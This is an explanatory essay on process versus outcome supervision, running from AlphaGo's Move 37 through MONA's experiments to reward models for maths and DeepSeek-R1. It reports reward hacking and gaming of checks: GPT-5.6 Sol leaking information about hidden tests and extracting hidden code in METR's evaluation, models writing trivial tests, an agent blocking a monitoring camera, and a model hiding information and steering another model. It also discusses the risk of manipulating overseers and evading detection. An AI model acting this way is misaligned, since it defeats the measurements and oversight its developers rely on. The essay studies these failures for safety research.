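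That is a very low probability for a move in Go. At most 36 stones were on the board, which left at least 325 empty points, so a player choosing at random would have picked this one about 30 times as often. However, the number is an estimate, by a network that had learned from human games, of how likely a person was to play the move. It isn't a count of what people did in that position, and it doesn't measure what they would think of the move once they saw it.

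AlphaGo could still find the move because its search used the probabilities learned from human moves only as a starting point. With the settings of the version that played Fan Hui, the search bonus for an untried move with a probability of one in ten thousand is 0.05 after 10,000 visits to the position and 0.5 after a million, on a scale where values run from −1 to +1. The program also rescaled the probabilities, which changes the exact figures. A long enough search will try the move, and the estimates that AlphaGo learned from the results of self-play can then favour it.

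Fan Hui, who was advising DeepMind by then, didn't know what to make of the move at first, and neither did the commentators. He said that after about ten seconds he saw how it connected with the 18 black stones already on the board. Opinion of the move rose after AlphaGo won the game. Ten years later, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, called it "a single creative play" that had demonstrated AI's potential.

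### Whether a judge could have approved it

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use Move 37 to show that reinforcement learning can find strategies that people can't evaluate. They describe the strategies that experts understand as lying under a spotlight, and say that AlphaGo's training had moved outside it. They write that the move looked like a blunder and baffled top players, and that a human overseer "could not have predicted how advantageous that move was". Their own training method rewards each action for how useful an overseer expects it to be, so they accept that it would miss some excellent moves.

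Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP and follows computer Go, disputed the example in a June 2025 interview with David Lindner of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the paper. Lee was away from the table when AlphaGo played the move. Filan says the video of the match shows Lee coming back and thinking hard about it, with no sign that he considers it foolish. The commentators call the move unusual but seem to understand it once they see it. Filan also says modern Go programs consider it the right move, which isn't true of all of AlphaGo's strange moves.

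His account is good evidence that experts wouldn't have rejected the move outright, but for the network to learn to play it from their grades, they would have to prefer it to the network's usual moves. If an expert gives Move 37 the same grade as those moves, g − b(s) is zero and the move's probability stays at one in ten thousand. Filan himself says that the commentators didn't see why it was necessarily the best move and remained somewhat sceptical. On this point, Farquhar and colleagues' example still holds despite his objection, although "baffled" may be too strong.

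The spectators also knew that the move was AlphaGo's. It had beaten Lee the day before, so they had reason to look for a hidden purpose in any move it made. An expert grading anonymous moves at ten seconds each would have had no such reason, and might have graded Move 37 as a beginner's error.

The expert also can't grade a move until she is shown it. A network that picks its moves according to their probabilities would play a move like Move 37 once in ten thousand such positions. DeepMind could have used a search to find candidates for the expert to grade, but a search guided by her grades would explore the move further only if she rated the positions after it highly.

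Lindner largely accepted Filan's description of the game, but he thought that a panel of experts who debated the move at length might have approved it, so a program might still have learned it from them. He said that a program trained on approval would not learn some exceptionally good moves, but it might still become significantly stronger than any human, because people are much better at evaluating moves than at inventing brilliant ones. In his own work, he often reads research proposals that he thinks are great but wouldn't have come up with himself.

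How far this holds in Go depends on how soon the point of a move becomes visible. Filan thinks some openings that programs have introduced are better examples than Move 37 of moves that people can't judge at sight. A player sees such a move and thinks of an obvious way to punish it, but the program answers with something she hadn't considered. After this happens two or three more times, she realises that her reply wasn't so good and that the original move was better than she had thought. Filan estimates that about ten moves of lookahead are often enough to see this, in a game of around 200 moves.

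A judge could therefore grade a move after playing out the next ten moves with the program's help. Her grade would still be her own opinion of a position, but it would depend on the program's choice of replies. If she played out all the remaining moves, she would only be recording who won, and the feedback would be outcome-derived. Lindner describes a similar range for human approval in general. The more closely a judge simulates what will happen and rates the simulated result, the better the program can perform, but the more the risks of training on results return.

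Experts' judgement can also change. Filan says that programs showed many accepted beliefs about openings to be wrong. A program also discovered the ring attack on KataGo, and people have since learned to carry it out. A professional today would grade some moves differently from one in 2015, and probably more accurately. But part of that improvement came from programs that had learned from wins and losses, so a DeepMind team that hired experts to grade AlphaGo's moves in 2015 would not have had it.

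### The proposed test with a 5-dan judge

Filan suggested an experiment to measure how much stronger a program can become than its judge. The judge would be a Go program about as strong as a 5-dan amateur, a good player but much weaker than a professional. Its value function would rate each of the learner's moves, and the learner would try to get the best rating for each move, with no reward for winning.

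Lindner called this a great proposal. He expected such a judge to give Move 37 a low value, and Filan agreed, though he thought a top professional of March 2016 might have rated it highly. He also suggested giving the amateur-level judge some lookahead. Neither spoke of the proposal as something already done. Lindner pointed out that open-source versions of AlphaGo exist and that training such systems is no longer very hard, and Filan thought a graduate student might manage it, perhaps with computing time from volunteers.

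The theory of policy iteration suggests that if the judge's values correctly predict how games between 5-dan players end, a learner that always picks the highest-valued move will do at least as well against a 5-dan opponent as the 5-dan player would. This is one round of improvement, whereas AlphaGo Zero went through many and re-estimated its values from new results as it improved. In the proposed experiment, the values remain the amateur's, so a move that works only with expert follow-up keeps its low rating even if the learner could follow it up well.

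The gain also depends on the judge rating moves better than it plays. QZero, which reached 5 dan without search, would be a convenient judge because its network rates every legal move, but it already tends to play the moves it rates highest. A learner that maximised those ratings would mostly reproduce QZero's play. It could improve more on a judge with a policy copied from amateurs and a separately trained value network. The result would therefore depend heavily on which 5-dan program the experimenter chose.

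A program's value function is also an imperfect substitute for a human judge. It would normally be trained on the results of earlier games, so its grades would be step feedback derived from outcomes, even though the learner's own wins and losses could not change them. The experiment would show how much a program can learn from a fixed, weaker judge. To find out whether a program can learn as much from independent human judgement, researchers would have to collect grades from human players who had not seen the games' results, train a program on those grades, and compare it with a program that copies the same players' moves.

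## When the final result is a flawed measure of success

The rules of Go define a win completely, so nobody had to ask whether AlphaGo's win was genuine when it played a move that surprised experts, such as Move 37. KataGo's training also rewarded the right result, even though the program failed to reach it in unusual positions and lost to weak adversaries. Most other tasks have no such clear result. Farquhar and colleagues note that even in StarCraft, a video game with a fairly well-defined winner, designers may assume limits they haven't written down, such as how many actions a player can make per minute. When a language model writes code or advises a business, the reward is only an estimate of how well it did, and training can exploit the errors in that estimate.

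### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means scoring highly in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. Suppose an automatic grader accepts 70% of a program's honest solutions, all of them correct, but 95% of the time it also accepts a trick that solves nothing. The program happens to use the trick once in a thousand attempts. The average score is still about 70%, so the trick has an advantage of 0.25, and training makes it more probable. As the trick spreads, the measured score climbs towards 95% while the share of problems the program solves falls towards zero. More training only gives the program more chances to find such a flaw.

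Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In the single-step kind, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken belief because people rate agreement highly. The multi-step kind takes at least two steps that earn a high return only in combination. For example, an early step might disable a check that a later step would have failed.

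Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward. This works only if somebody can recognise the behaviour as bad, which is harder when it is spread over several steps that each look harmless. A strategy that nobody understands may be brilliant, or it may have led to a situation where the reward is wrong. The second possibility doesn't arise in Go, because the reward is for winning, which is the actual goal.

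### Ought's argument, and a recent test

Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought base their case for process supervision on this problem. Designers can't write down a goal such as "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so they use measures that don't fully separate what seems good from what is good. As systems become more capable, more and more effort goes into scoring well on those measures. Some system will eventually tamper with a sensor or corrupt an institution if that is easier than doing the task well. They argue that process supervision doesn't require training the system on a measure of the final result, so there is no such measure to game.

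They see a second benefit of process supervision for tasks whose results arrive too late or cost too much to collect, such as predicting a vaccine's long-term effects. A system can train by predicting what will happen in 30 minutes and checking its answers, but it can't train this way to predict what will happen in 30 years.

The argument depends on how good the judge is, because a judgement of a step is also a measure that can be wrong. In 2022, the argument was mainly a warning about the future. Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote then that "we don't yet have AI systems that are good at gaming our metrics", but that is now out of date.

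In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. This is the time people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, and, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, it doesn't measure how long the model can keep running. In some attempts, the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task prohibited, which METR counts as cheating. In one task, it packed code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts:

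| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Excluding the attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which the tasks give reliable estimates. The model's detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software.

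This was a test of a finished model, so it doesn't show that rewards for final results taught the model to cheat. METR believes prompts and the wording of tasks also affect how often models cheat. But the estimates differ by a factor of more than 20 depending on what counts as success, and a developer who trained a model on the most lenient score would be rewarding the cheating.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's misbehaviour, much of which was easy to see. If later models misbehaved much less visibly often, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to evade detection. Changing the reward whenever somebody notices a problem would not correct hidden misbehaviour.

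### Why rewards for steps are not enough

Giving each step its own reward seems to follow from Ought's argument, but most training methods then recombine the rewards by training each action on the return, which includes every later reward. In Go, this is how a win at the end becomes feedback on the opening. It also means that an early step gets credit for raising later steps' scores, even if it does so by corrupting the test used to score them.

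Farquhar and colleagues built a two-step programming task to show this. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads a short Python problem and writes ten tests for it, each with an input and the expected output. It then writes code to solve the problem. A fixed copy of the same model grades the tests, giving each one 1 point if its input is valid and its output correct, 0.3 if only one of these holds, and 0 otherwise. By design, the grade does not depend on how well the tests cover the problem. The reward for the code depends mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passes, and the reward for the tests counts a tenth as much.

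Ten copies of one easy test therefore get the same grade as ten varied ones. Suppose the model's code passes six varied tests out of ten, but all ten copies of the easy test. Leaving out some small bonuses and penalties, the rewards are:

| Tests written | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Total credited to writing the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| One easy test ten times | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

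Each step has its own reward, but ordinary training still favours the easy tests because it credits the step that wrote the tests with the reward for the code. Farquhar and colleagues write that step rewards used this way encourage a process that both looks good and scores well at the end.

### How MONA changes the objective

Their remedy is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action a_t that maximises

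r(s_t, a_t) + E[γ·r(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) + γ²·r(s_{t+2}, a_{t+2}) + …]

Myopic training drops everything after the first term and maximises

r(s_t, a_t)

which is the same as setting the discount factor γ to zero. In the programming task, the credit for writing tests is then 0.1 in both rows of the table, so training has no reason to prefer the easy tests.

In Go, the myopic objective alone would be nearly useless, because every reward before the last move is zero. MONA therefore adds an approval term r_A, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, and maximises

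r(s_t, a_t) + r_A(s_t, a_t)

The imagined AlphaGo that learned from an expert's grades used this objective, with her grade for each move as the approval. The foresight comes from the overseer, and training doesn't carry later rewards back to earlier steps. The training program cuts each recorded episode into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each reward, and runs the usual policy update.

An overseer can score an action by hand, train a reward model, or commission a research project to assess it, but her approval must not use observations of what the action led to. The immediate reward r can still come from observation, as when the training program runs the model's code and counts how many tests it passes.

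A model trained with MONA can still carry out long plans, just as a model trained to predict one token at a time can write a coherent paragraph. But training now rewards an action for what it makes possible later only where the overseer foresees it. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this using a diagram of which variables influence which. Under ordinary training, an agent has an incentive to control every later situation and reward, while under MONA that incentive covers only the current situation, reward and approval.

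### What the models learned in the programming task

The team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning using the same rewards, with ten training runs for each. They used 649 of their 1,149 programming problems for training and kept the other 500 for evaluation. Gemini was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. They acknowledge that the instruction probably affected what the model tried during training.

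At first, both methods taught the model to make fewer obvious mistakes. After 300 to 400 training steps, the tests it wrote began to differ between the two methods. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of every word, the model under ordinary training tested only single words and an empty string. Under MONA, it also tested whole sentences and single letters, though both sets of tests contained errors.

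After about 500 steps, ordinary training had produced clear reward hacking. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, the model wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its code returned the list unchanged, while the model trained with MONA called Python's sorting function. A penalty of 0.002 per character slightly favored the wrong solution, because leaving out the function call saved eight characters, or 0.016. Later in ordinary training, the model returned a fixed value that matched its repeated test.

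MONA earned less of the reward the team measured during training, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests. The grader never rewarded good coverage, so MONA can't have learned it from the grades. More likely, the model already wrote reasonably varied tests, and nothing in its training pushed it to make them easier. A model that starts with poor tests might therefore need an overseer who checks coverage.

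### The gridworld

In a second experiment, an agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes. Its designers want it to push one box into a hole in the corner. It gets +1 for each box that goes in and −0.01 for every step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole.

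Suppose the intended solution takes 8 steps and the hack takes 20. The intended solution earns 1 − 0.08 = 0.92, and the hack earns 2 − 0.20 = 1.80. The designers also have a correct reward, hidden from the agent, that gives −1 for the second box. Under this reward, the hack earns 1 − 1 − 0.20 = −0.20.

Farquhar and colleagues computed the best policy under the correct reward and used its value function as the approval. They then varied the horizon, the number of steps over which the agent adds up its own rewards. A horizon of 1 is MONA, and a horizon as long as the episode is ordinary reinforcement learning. With perfect approval, the agent did what the designers wanted at a horizon of 1 but learned to block the camera at longer horizons.

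The team also added random noise to the approval to simulate a less reliable overseer. The agent then needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without reward hacking. The step penalty helps explain why noise matters so much. Under the best policy, being one step closer to the goal raises the value by only 0.01, so even modest noise can hide which direction is right. An agent with a longer horizon can find the right direction by looking ahead to the +1 reward for a box.

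Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval, so very noisy approval can be worse than none. In another version of the task, blocking the camera took more boxes and more steps, which made longer horizons safe. A designer who doesn't know what hacks are possible can't rely on this and has to choose a cautious horizon.

These agents calculated their actions exactly, without a neural network. The team also trained neural networks using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy gradient method, with similar results. One test started with a network that always blocked the camera. Trained with MONA, it learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a network trained from scratch. So MONA doesn't work only by keeping the agent from discovering the hack.

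MONA's overseer in the gridworld is unusually good because its approval comes from a policy computed with the correct reward. This setup separates the effect of a short horizon from that of poor judgement, but it doesn't show that anyone could build such an overseer for a real task.

There seems to be little independent follow-up. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the published gridworld code and replaced the perfect approval with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated the probability of the intended behaviour and the probability of reward hacking, and the approval was the difference between them. The table compares his best run with the original results, which Heath read from the released data and did not produce by new training:

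| Training with PPO | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (original data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval (original data) | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

With learned approval, the agent never hacked, but it presumably failed at the task in the remaining 88% of episodes. It could hardly push one box into the hole, so it had little chance to cheat with two. Heath trained this agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each configuration once. He acknowledges that longer training might bring back either the intended behaviour or the hacking. His pilot therefore does not show whether MONA works with an imperfect, learned overseer.

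### Approval that uses observed outcomes

The ban on using observed outcomes rules out many convenient ways to produce feedback on steps, including AlphaGo Zero's search targets, which derive from wins and losses. Deriving step feedback from results is harmless in Go because winning is the actual goal, but step feedback derived from a flawed measure of success has the same flaw.

In a third experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them. Under ordinary training, but not under MONA, it learned to hide information in its summaries that it wasn't supposed to use. The team then had a second model, which was no longer learning, finish the task from the first model's summary, and used the resulting score as approval. Training still optimised only one step ahead, but the hidden information came back because the first model had learned to steer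 the second.

Approval can also reintroduce the flaw without any observation, if the overseer tries to predict the score. Farquhar and colleagues discuss an overseer who consults a prediction market. In the gridworld, traders who saw the agent block the camera would bet on a high score, and the overseer would approve the move without knowing that it was a hack. One of the paper's theorems shows that if the approval equals the expected future reward under the best possible policy, MONA finds the policy with the highest reward. With a flawed reward, that policy is the hack. An overseer therefore has to judge whether an action helps with what she wants, which may differ from what the reward measures.

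Farquhar and colleagues consider it safest for the overseer to approve an action only if it would help her finish the task herself. But this is very restrictive, because she would have to be able to carry out the whole plan. They expect it will often be better for her to estimate how useful the action is if the agent continues the task, without watching what it does next. She can then approve a plan that she understands but couldn't have carried out.

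### Misleading the overseer in a single step

MONA doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking. If an overseer overrates confident explanations, training will produce them. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Steven Byrnes expects a model trained on approval to explain its proposals more and more elaborately, until the explanations become subtle manipulation and, where the overseer can't check them, disinformation.

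According to Byrnes, Karnofsky replies that making a proposal look better than it is isn't the kind of behaviour that leads to an AI escaping human control. Byrnes tentatively accepts this. He also agrees that the method solves the narrow problem it addresses, in which a system learns to repeat harmful real-world actions because they raised its score. The method prevents this because a step's actual consequences never affect its rating.

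The reply is weaker when a single step can do a lot of harm. A step might be one email or an entire piece of software, and an overseer can miss more in the software. Farquhar and colleagues say that steps should be much smaller than any that could have an unacceptably dangerous effect. They don't know how small steps would have to be for systems far more capable than people. They recommend combining MONA with methods that help overseers judge individual steps.

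### Whether long-term goals could return

Removing a model's incentive for a long-term strategy may not stop it from pursuing one. Farquhar and colleagues say that *Arguments against myopic training*, a 2020 post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, questions the value of such training because a model may learn to optimise for something on its own while it runs. They accept that a model with a stable character might pursue reward hacks that its training never directly encouraged.

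Byrnes describes one way this could happen. To predict what an overseer will approve, a model has to anticipate her expectations about the future, so it needs expectations of its own. Those expectations will tend to go together with approval, and training may turn them into preferences about what happens later. Training would correct a model that gave up approval now for a later benefit, but it strengthens long-term preferences as long as they help the model win approval at each step. They might conflict with approval only in a new situation, when it could be too late for training to correct them.

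According to Byrnes, Karnofsky agrees that this could happen but thinks it noticeably less likely than trouble from directly rewarding unintended results. Byrnes thinks the problem is still serious and would have to be solved by working directly on the model's motivations. MONA's experiments give little support to either view, since they used small tasks and measured behaviour without examining the preferences the models had developed.

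### Whether the method can produce capable systems

Byrnes feels more strongly about another objection, that a very capable system trained this way might be unable to do anything significant. He compares it to an employee who is certain, each time she is about to send an email, that the world will end when she sends it and that her boss will then judge her on that email alone. She writes whatever will look best to her boss and doesn't care what the recipient will do. An ordinary employee, even a lazy one, knows that she will have to deal with the reply.

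The boss also knows less about the project than the employee does. Byrnes imagines an AI designing an aeroplane that proposes to ask a bolt supplier about the temperature used to treat its steel. The question could be excellent, but an overseer would need to know a great deal about the design to tell. Since the AI aims only for approval, the overseer has to pick out the useful proposal from perhaps a thousand that look similar. Suppose one proposal is 0.2 better than the other 999, which are all equally good, and the overseer's ratings are typically off by 0.1. The useful proposal then gets the highest rating only about one time in eight, because some of the others will be overrated by more than 0.3.

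Asking for information creates a similar difficulty. If the AI proposes to buy a laser safety standard for $225 because it is unsure about a rule, the overseer can't tell whether it is unsure. She can reward requests for seeming useful to her, but not for resolving the AI's uncertainty.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than ordinary training. They answer, as Lindner did for Go, that people are better at evaluating plans than at producing them, so a system trained on approval can still outperform its overseer. But this requires the overseer to judge the steps accurately, and in Byrnes's aeroplane example she can't.

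The programming task shows that when the reward is flawed, better work can receive a lower reward. But the task had only two steps, and the overseer needed no knowledge of a long project. Answering Byrnes would require testing MONA on a task with many steps, where the agent learns things the overseer doesn't know. Byrnes is unsure of his objections. They assume that future systems will learn through a particular kind of reinforcement learning, and he worries that he has missed good counterarguments by not looking hard enough.

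Competition could also work against the method. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that a developer can almost always improve a system on any one measure by training the whole system on it. The parts then lose their separate meanings, and people can no longer check them one at a time. They point out that systems trained this way overtook hand-structured ones in image recognition and language processing, and they expect strong pressure to do the same elsewhere. They hope that good process-based systems will reduce the pressure, and that people will choose them for the most important uses if early advanced systems cause trouble. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, but proposed it for much more capable ones, and for cases where developers can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitoring to find them all.

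## Language models: feedback on reasoning steps compared with feedback on answers

Most comparisons of the two kinds of feedback in language models use maths problems, because a program can check the answer and a person can check the working. Most of the methods discussed for Go have a counterpart there:

| Go | A maths problem |
|---|---|
| The position | The problem and the solution so far |
| A move | The next line of the solution |
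| The winner | Whether the final answer is right |
| Copying human moves | Copying human-written solutions |
| A value network trained on results | An outcome reward model, trained on right and wrong final answers |
| An expert's marks for moves | People's labels for lines, used to train a process reward model |
| Playing a position out many times | Finishing a partial solution many times |

The analogy with Go is weakest when judging the final result, because a win counts in full however badly the winner played, whereas a model can reach the right answer to a maths problem through faulty reasoning. That reasoning is no use to a student who wants to follow the solution, and it may fail on the next problem. Experiments therefore need to assess the reasoning as well as the answer.

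### School maths, 2022

Uesato and colleagues published the first thorough comparison in 2022, using a DeepMind model far weaker than today's models. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school word problems with whole-number answers. They counted wrong final answers, and they also had people check 200 solutions with right answers from each main model and count how many contained a mistake in the working.

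For outcome supervision, the researchers showed the model five worked examples and had it write 96 solutions to each training problem. They kept the solutions with the right final answer, trained the model to reproduce them, and repeated this for up to five rounds. This resembles Jang's simplified scheme for Go, in which a player trains on the games it won. For process supervision, they trained the model on the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K. Nobody judged the model's own steps, so this part of the experiment tests imitation.

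In the test, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem. Either the most common answer won, or a reward model's scores decided. In some versions, the team also used a reward model in training, to select which of the model's own solutions it should learn to reproduce. The main results were:

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Faulty working among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
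| Own solutions with right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Own solutions selected by outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
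| Human solutions, then own solutions selected by outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then own steps selected by process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The models in the first two rows get nearly the same number of final answers wrong, although a final answer takes one to four tokens and a full solution takes hundreds. They differ in their working. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model correctly finds that he uses six masks a day, but then writes that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies by two. Its answer, 12, is right, so a check of the final answer marks the solution correct.

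The figures for faulty working are rough because the raters disagreed about many solutions. If both raters had to find a mistake, the rates in the first two rows were 7.9% and 4.8%. If one rater was enough, they were 31.7% and 18.0%. Outcome supervision did worse by either standard.

The result in the sixth row is more surprising, because nobody judged this model's steps and the only human solutions it used were the five worked examples. Its rate of faulty working fell from 12.4% to 5.5% when the outcome reward model selected its training solutions. The reward model was trained only on whether final answers were right, but its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a network than working out the final answer to check it.

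They warn that this may be specific to maths, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. Outside maths, if a model can raise users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them, a reward model trained on those reports could learn to give manipulation high scores.

The last row comes closest to an expert marking moves. Its process reward model learned from human labels on 9,856 steps in 1,560 solutions. At each line, the solver wrote 96 candidates, kept the one with the highest score and continued from there. The team treated each line as a separate episode, as MONA does. The results were about the same as with the outcome reward model, so human step labels gave no visible advantage here. But there were few labels, and the process reward model was a copy of the outcome reward model that had been trained further.

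### 800,000 labelled steps, 2023

Lightman and colleagues collected many more labels and used harder problems, from the MATH benchmark. Their models were versions of GPT-4, so this comparison is also dated. Labellers marked each line of a model's solution positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for lines that were either misleading or valid but unhelpful. After filtering, the training set had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

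The team mostly showed labellers wrong solutions that the current process reward model had rated highly. The model must have scored at least one step wrongly in each of these, so the labels corrected its errors. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random.

Lightman and colleagues used their reward models only to select among solutions from a fixed model, which they did not train with reinforcement learning. This model generated up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The process reward model estimated the chance that each line was correct, and a solution's score was the product of these estimates. A solution with ten lines estimated at 0.98 each scores 0.82. If the estimate for one line drops to 0.30, the score drops to 0.25.

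The solutions chosen by the process reward model were right for 78.2% of the problems. It clearly beat both the outcome reward model and majority voting, which takes the most common answer, and its lead grew as the number of solutions increased. The outcome reward model was only slightly better than majority voting. The team also tested all three methods on recent exams that the models could not have seen in training, with 100 solutions per question:

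| Exam | Process reward model | Outcome reward model | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (maths competitions) | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All 234 questions | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

On the three AP exams, which American students take for university credit, the outcome reward model did worse than majority voting, which picks the most common answer. Its small overall lead over majority voting came from the competition problems, where the most common answer was usually wrong.

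This isn't a clean comparison because the two reward models had different training sets. The outcome reward model learned from about ten times as many solutions, and the process reward model learned from solutions chosen to fool it. Lightman and colleagues ran a second experiment with much smaller reward models, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. All the small models learned from the same solutions. Some were trained on the large model's label for each step, some on its single label for the whole solution, and some only on whether the final answer was correct. Step labels gave the best results for every amount of data. Whole-solution labels did better than final-answer checks because they marked solutions as wrong when they reached the right answer by wrong reasoning.

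The team attributes the advantage to credit assignment. Suppose 95% of the solutions to a hard problem are wrong. Learning that one of them is wrong gives −log₂ 0.95, or about 0.07 bits of information. Learning which of ten lines contains the first mistake can give up to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

This may also explain why Uesato and colleagues found little difference between the two methods. In the small-scale experiment, a small amount of process supervision gave about the same results as a large amount of outcome supervision, and a difference appeared as more steps were labelled. The harder problems probably also contributed to the difference, since longer solutions have more steps that can go wrong.

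Lightman and colleagues say process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the method they consider safer also performed better. They showed this by using reward models to choose among existing solutions. Reinforcement learning is a harder test of a reward model, because training can shift the solver toward solutions that the reward model overrates.

### Step labels from repeated completions

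Collecting hundreds of thousands of human labels is expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues, 2023) instead labels each step automatically, by checking whether solutions continued from that step reach the correct answer. A second language model, the completer, finishes the solution from that step eight times, and a program compares the eight final answers with the known answer. The step's label can be the fraction that are right, or it can be 1 if at least one is right and 0 otherwise.

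In the earlier multiplication of 17 by 24, the completer would probably reach 408 every time when continuing from the correct first line. The second line wrongly gives 17 times 4 as 58, so from there it would reach 408 only if it corrected the mistake. If it did so in one of eight attempts, the fractional label would fall from 1 to 0.125, but the all-or-nothing label would stay at 1.

Before they had value networks, Go programs used playouts in the same way to judge a position. Peiyi Wang and colleagues name Monte Carlo tree search as their inspiration, but their method only runs playouts from the positions in an existing solution. It has no opponent, builds no tree, and has no rule for choosing which continuations to explore. The process reward model trained on the labels then serves as a value network, predicting in one pass how the completions would turn out.

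The outcome reward model of Uesato and colleagues estimates much the same thing. Its label for each step is the result of the one solution containing that step, whereas a fractional label averages the results of eight continuations. Averaging makes the label less noisy, but the information still comes from final answers, so this is outcome-derived step feedback in the terms used for Go.

Peiyi Wang and colleagues trained their reward model on the all-or-nothing labels because these fitted a standard language-model set-up. If the completer recovers from a faulty step 20% of the time, at least one of eight attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, so the faulty step usually gets a good label. On a very hard problem, the completer might succeed only 5% of the time after a sound step, which would then get a good label just 34% of the time. The label therefore depends on the completer's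 ability, just as the value of a Go position depends on who plays the rest of the game.

Unlike Lightman and colleagues, they also used their reward models for reinforcement learning. One version rewarded the solver after every step, and the other used an outcome reward model's score at the end. For Mistral-7B, a small open model, the share of problems solved was:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
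| Before reinforcement learning | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Reward at the end | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| Reward after every step | 84.1% | 33.0% |

Rewarding steps worked better than rewarding answers for a second small model, LLaMA2-7B, by 2.4 points on GSM8K and 0.8 on MATH. This supports the claim that more detailed feedback helps even when all of it derives from outcomes, though the advantage is small. The reward at the end also came from a network that could be wrong, although a program could have checked the answers directly.

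Labels of this kind are much less useful for finding mistakes. A step that can still lead to the right answer isn't necessarily correct. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ProcessBench, a test in which a judge has to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The score, called F1, runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if the judge does well on both faulty and sound solutions. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on Math-Shepherd's labels scored 28.9, while one built on the same base model and trained on the human labels of Lightman and colleagues scored 56.5.

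### Why rewards for answers became common

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how far a model could get without feedback on its reasoning steps. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with no human-written reasoning to imitate at that stage. A program checked the model's final answers to maths problems and ran its code on prepared tests. The model also got a reward for putting its reasoning between the required markers, but no reward depended on what the reasoning contained.

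For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions. If solution i earned the reward r_i, its advantage was

A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, and we ignore the reward for format, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a solution gets that solution's advantage. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Apart from some limits on the size of each update, this is the rule from AlphaGo's self-play stage, with the group's average reward as the baseline.

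A solution could run to 32,768 tokens, and later in training to 65,536, so the feedback on any one token was extremely noisy. DeepSeek compensated by having the model write about 5.3 million solutions, 512 for each of 10,400 updates. That is roughly four times the number of games AlphaGo's policy network played in its self-play stage. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions also grew longer, and it began to recheck its work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek did not specifically reward this.

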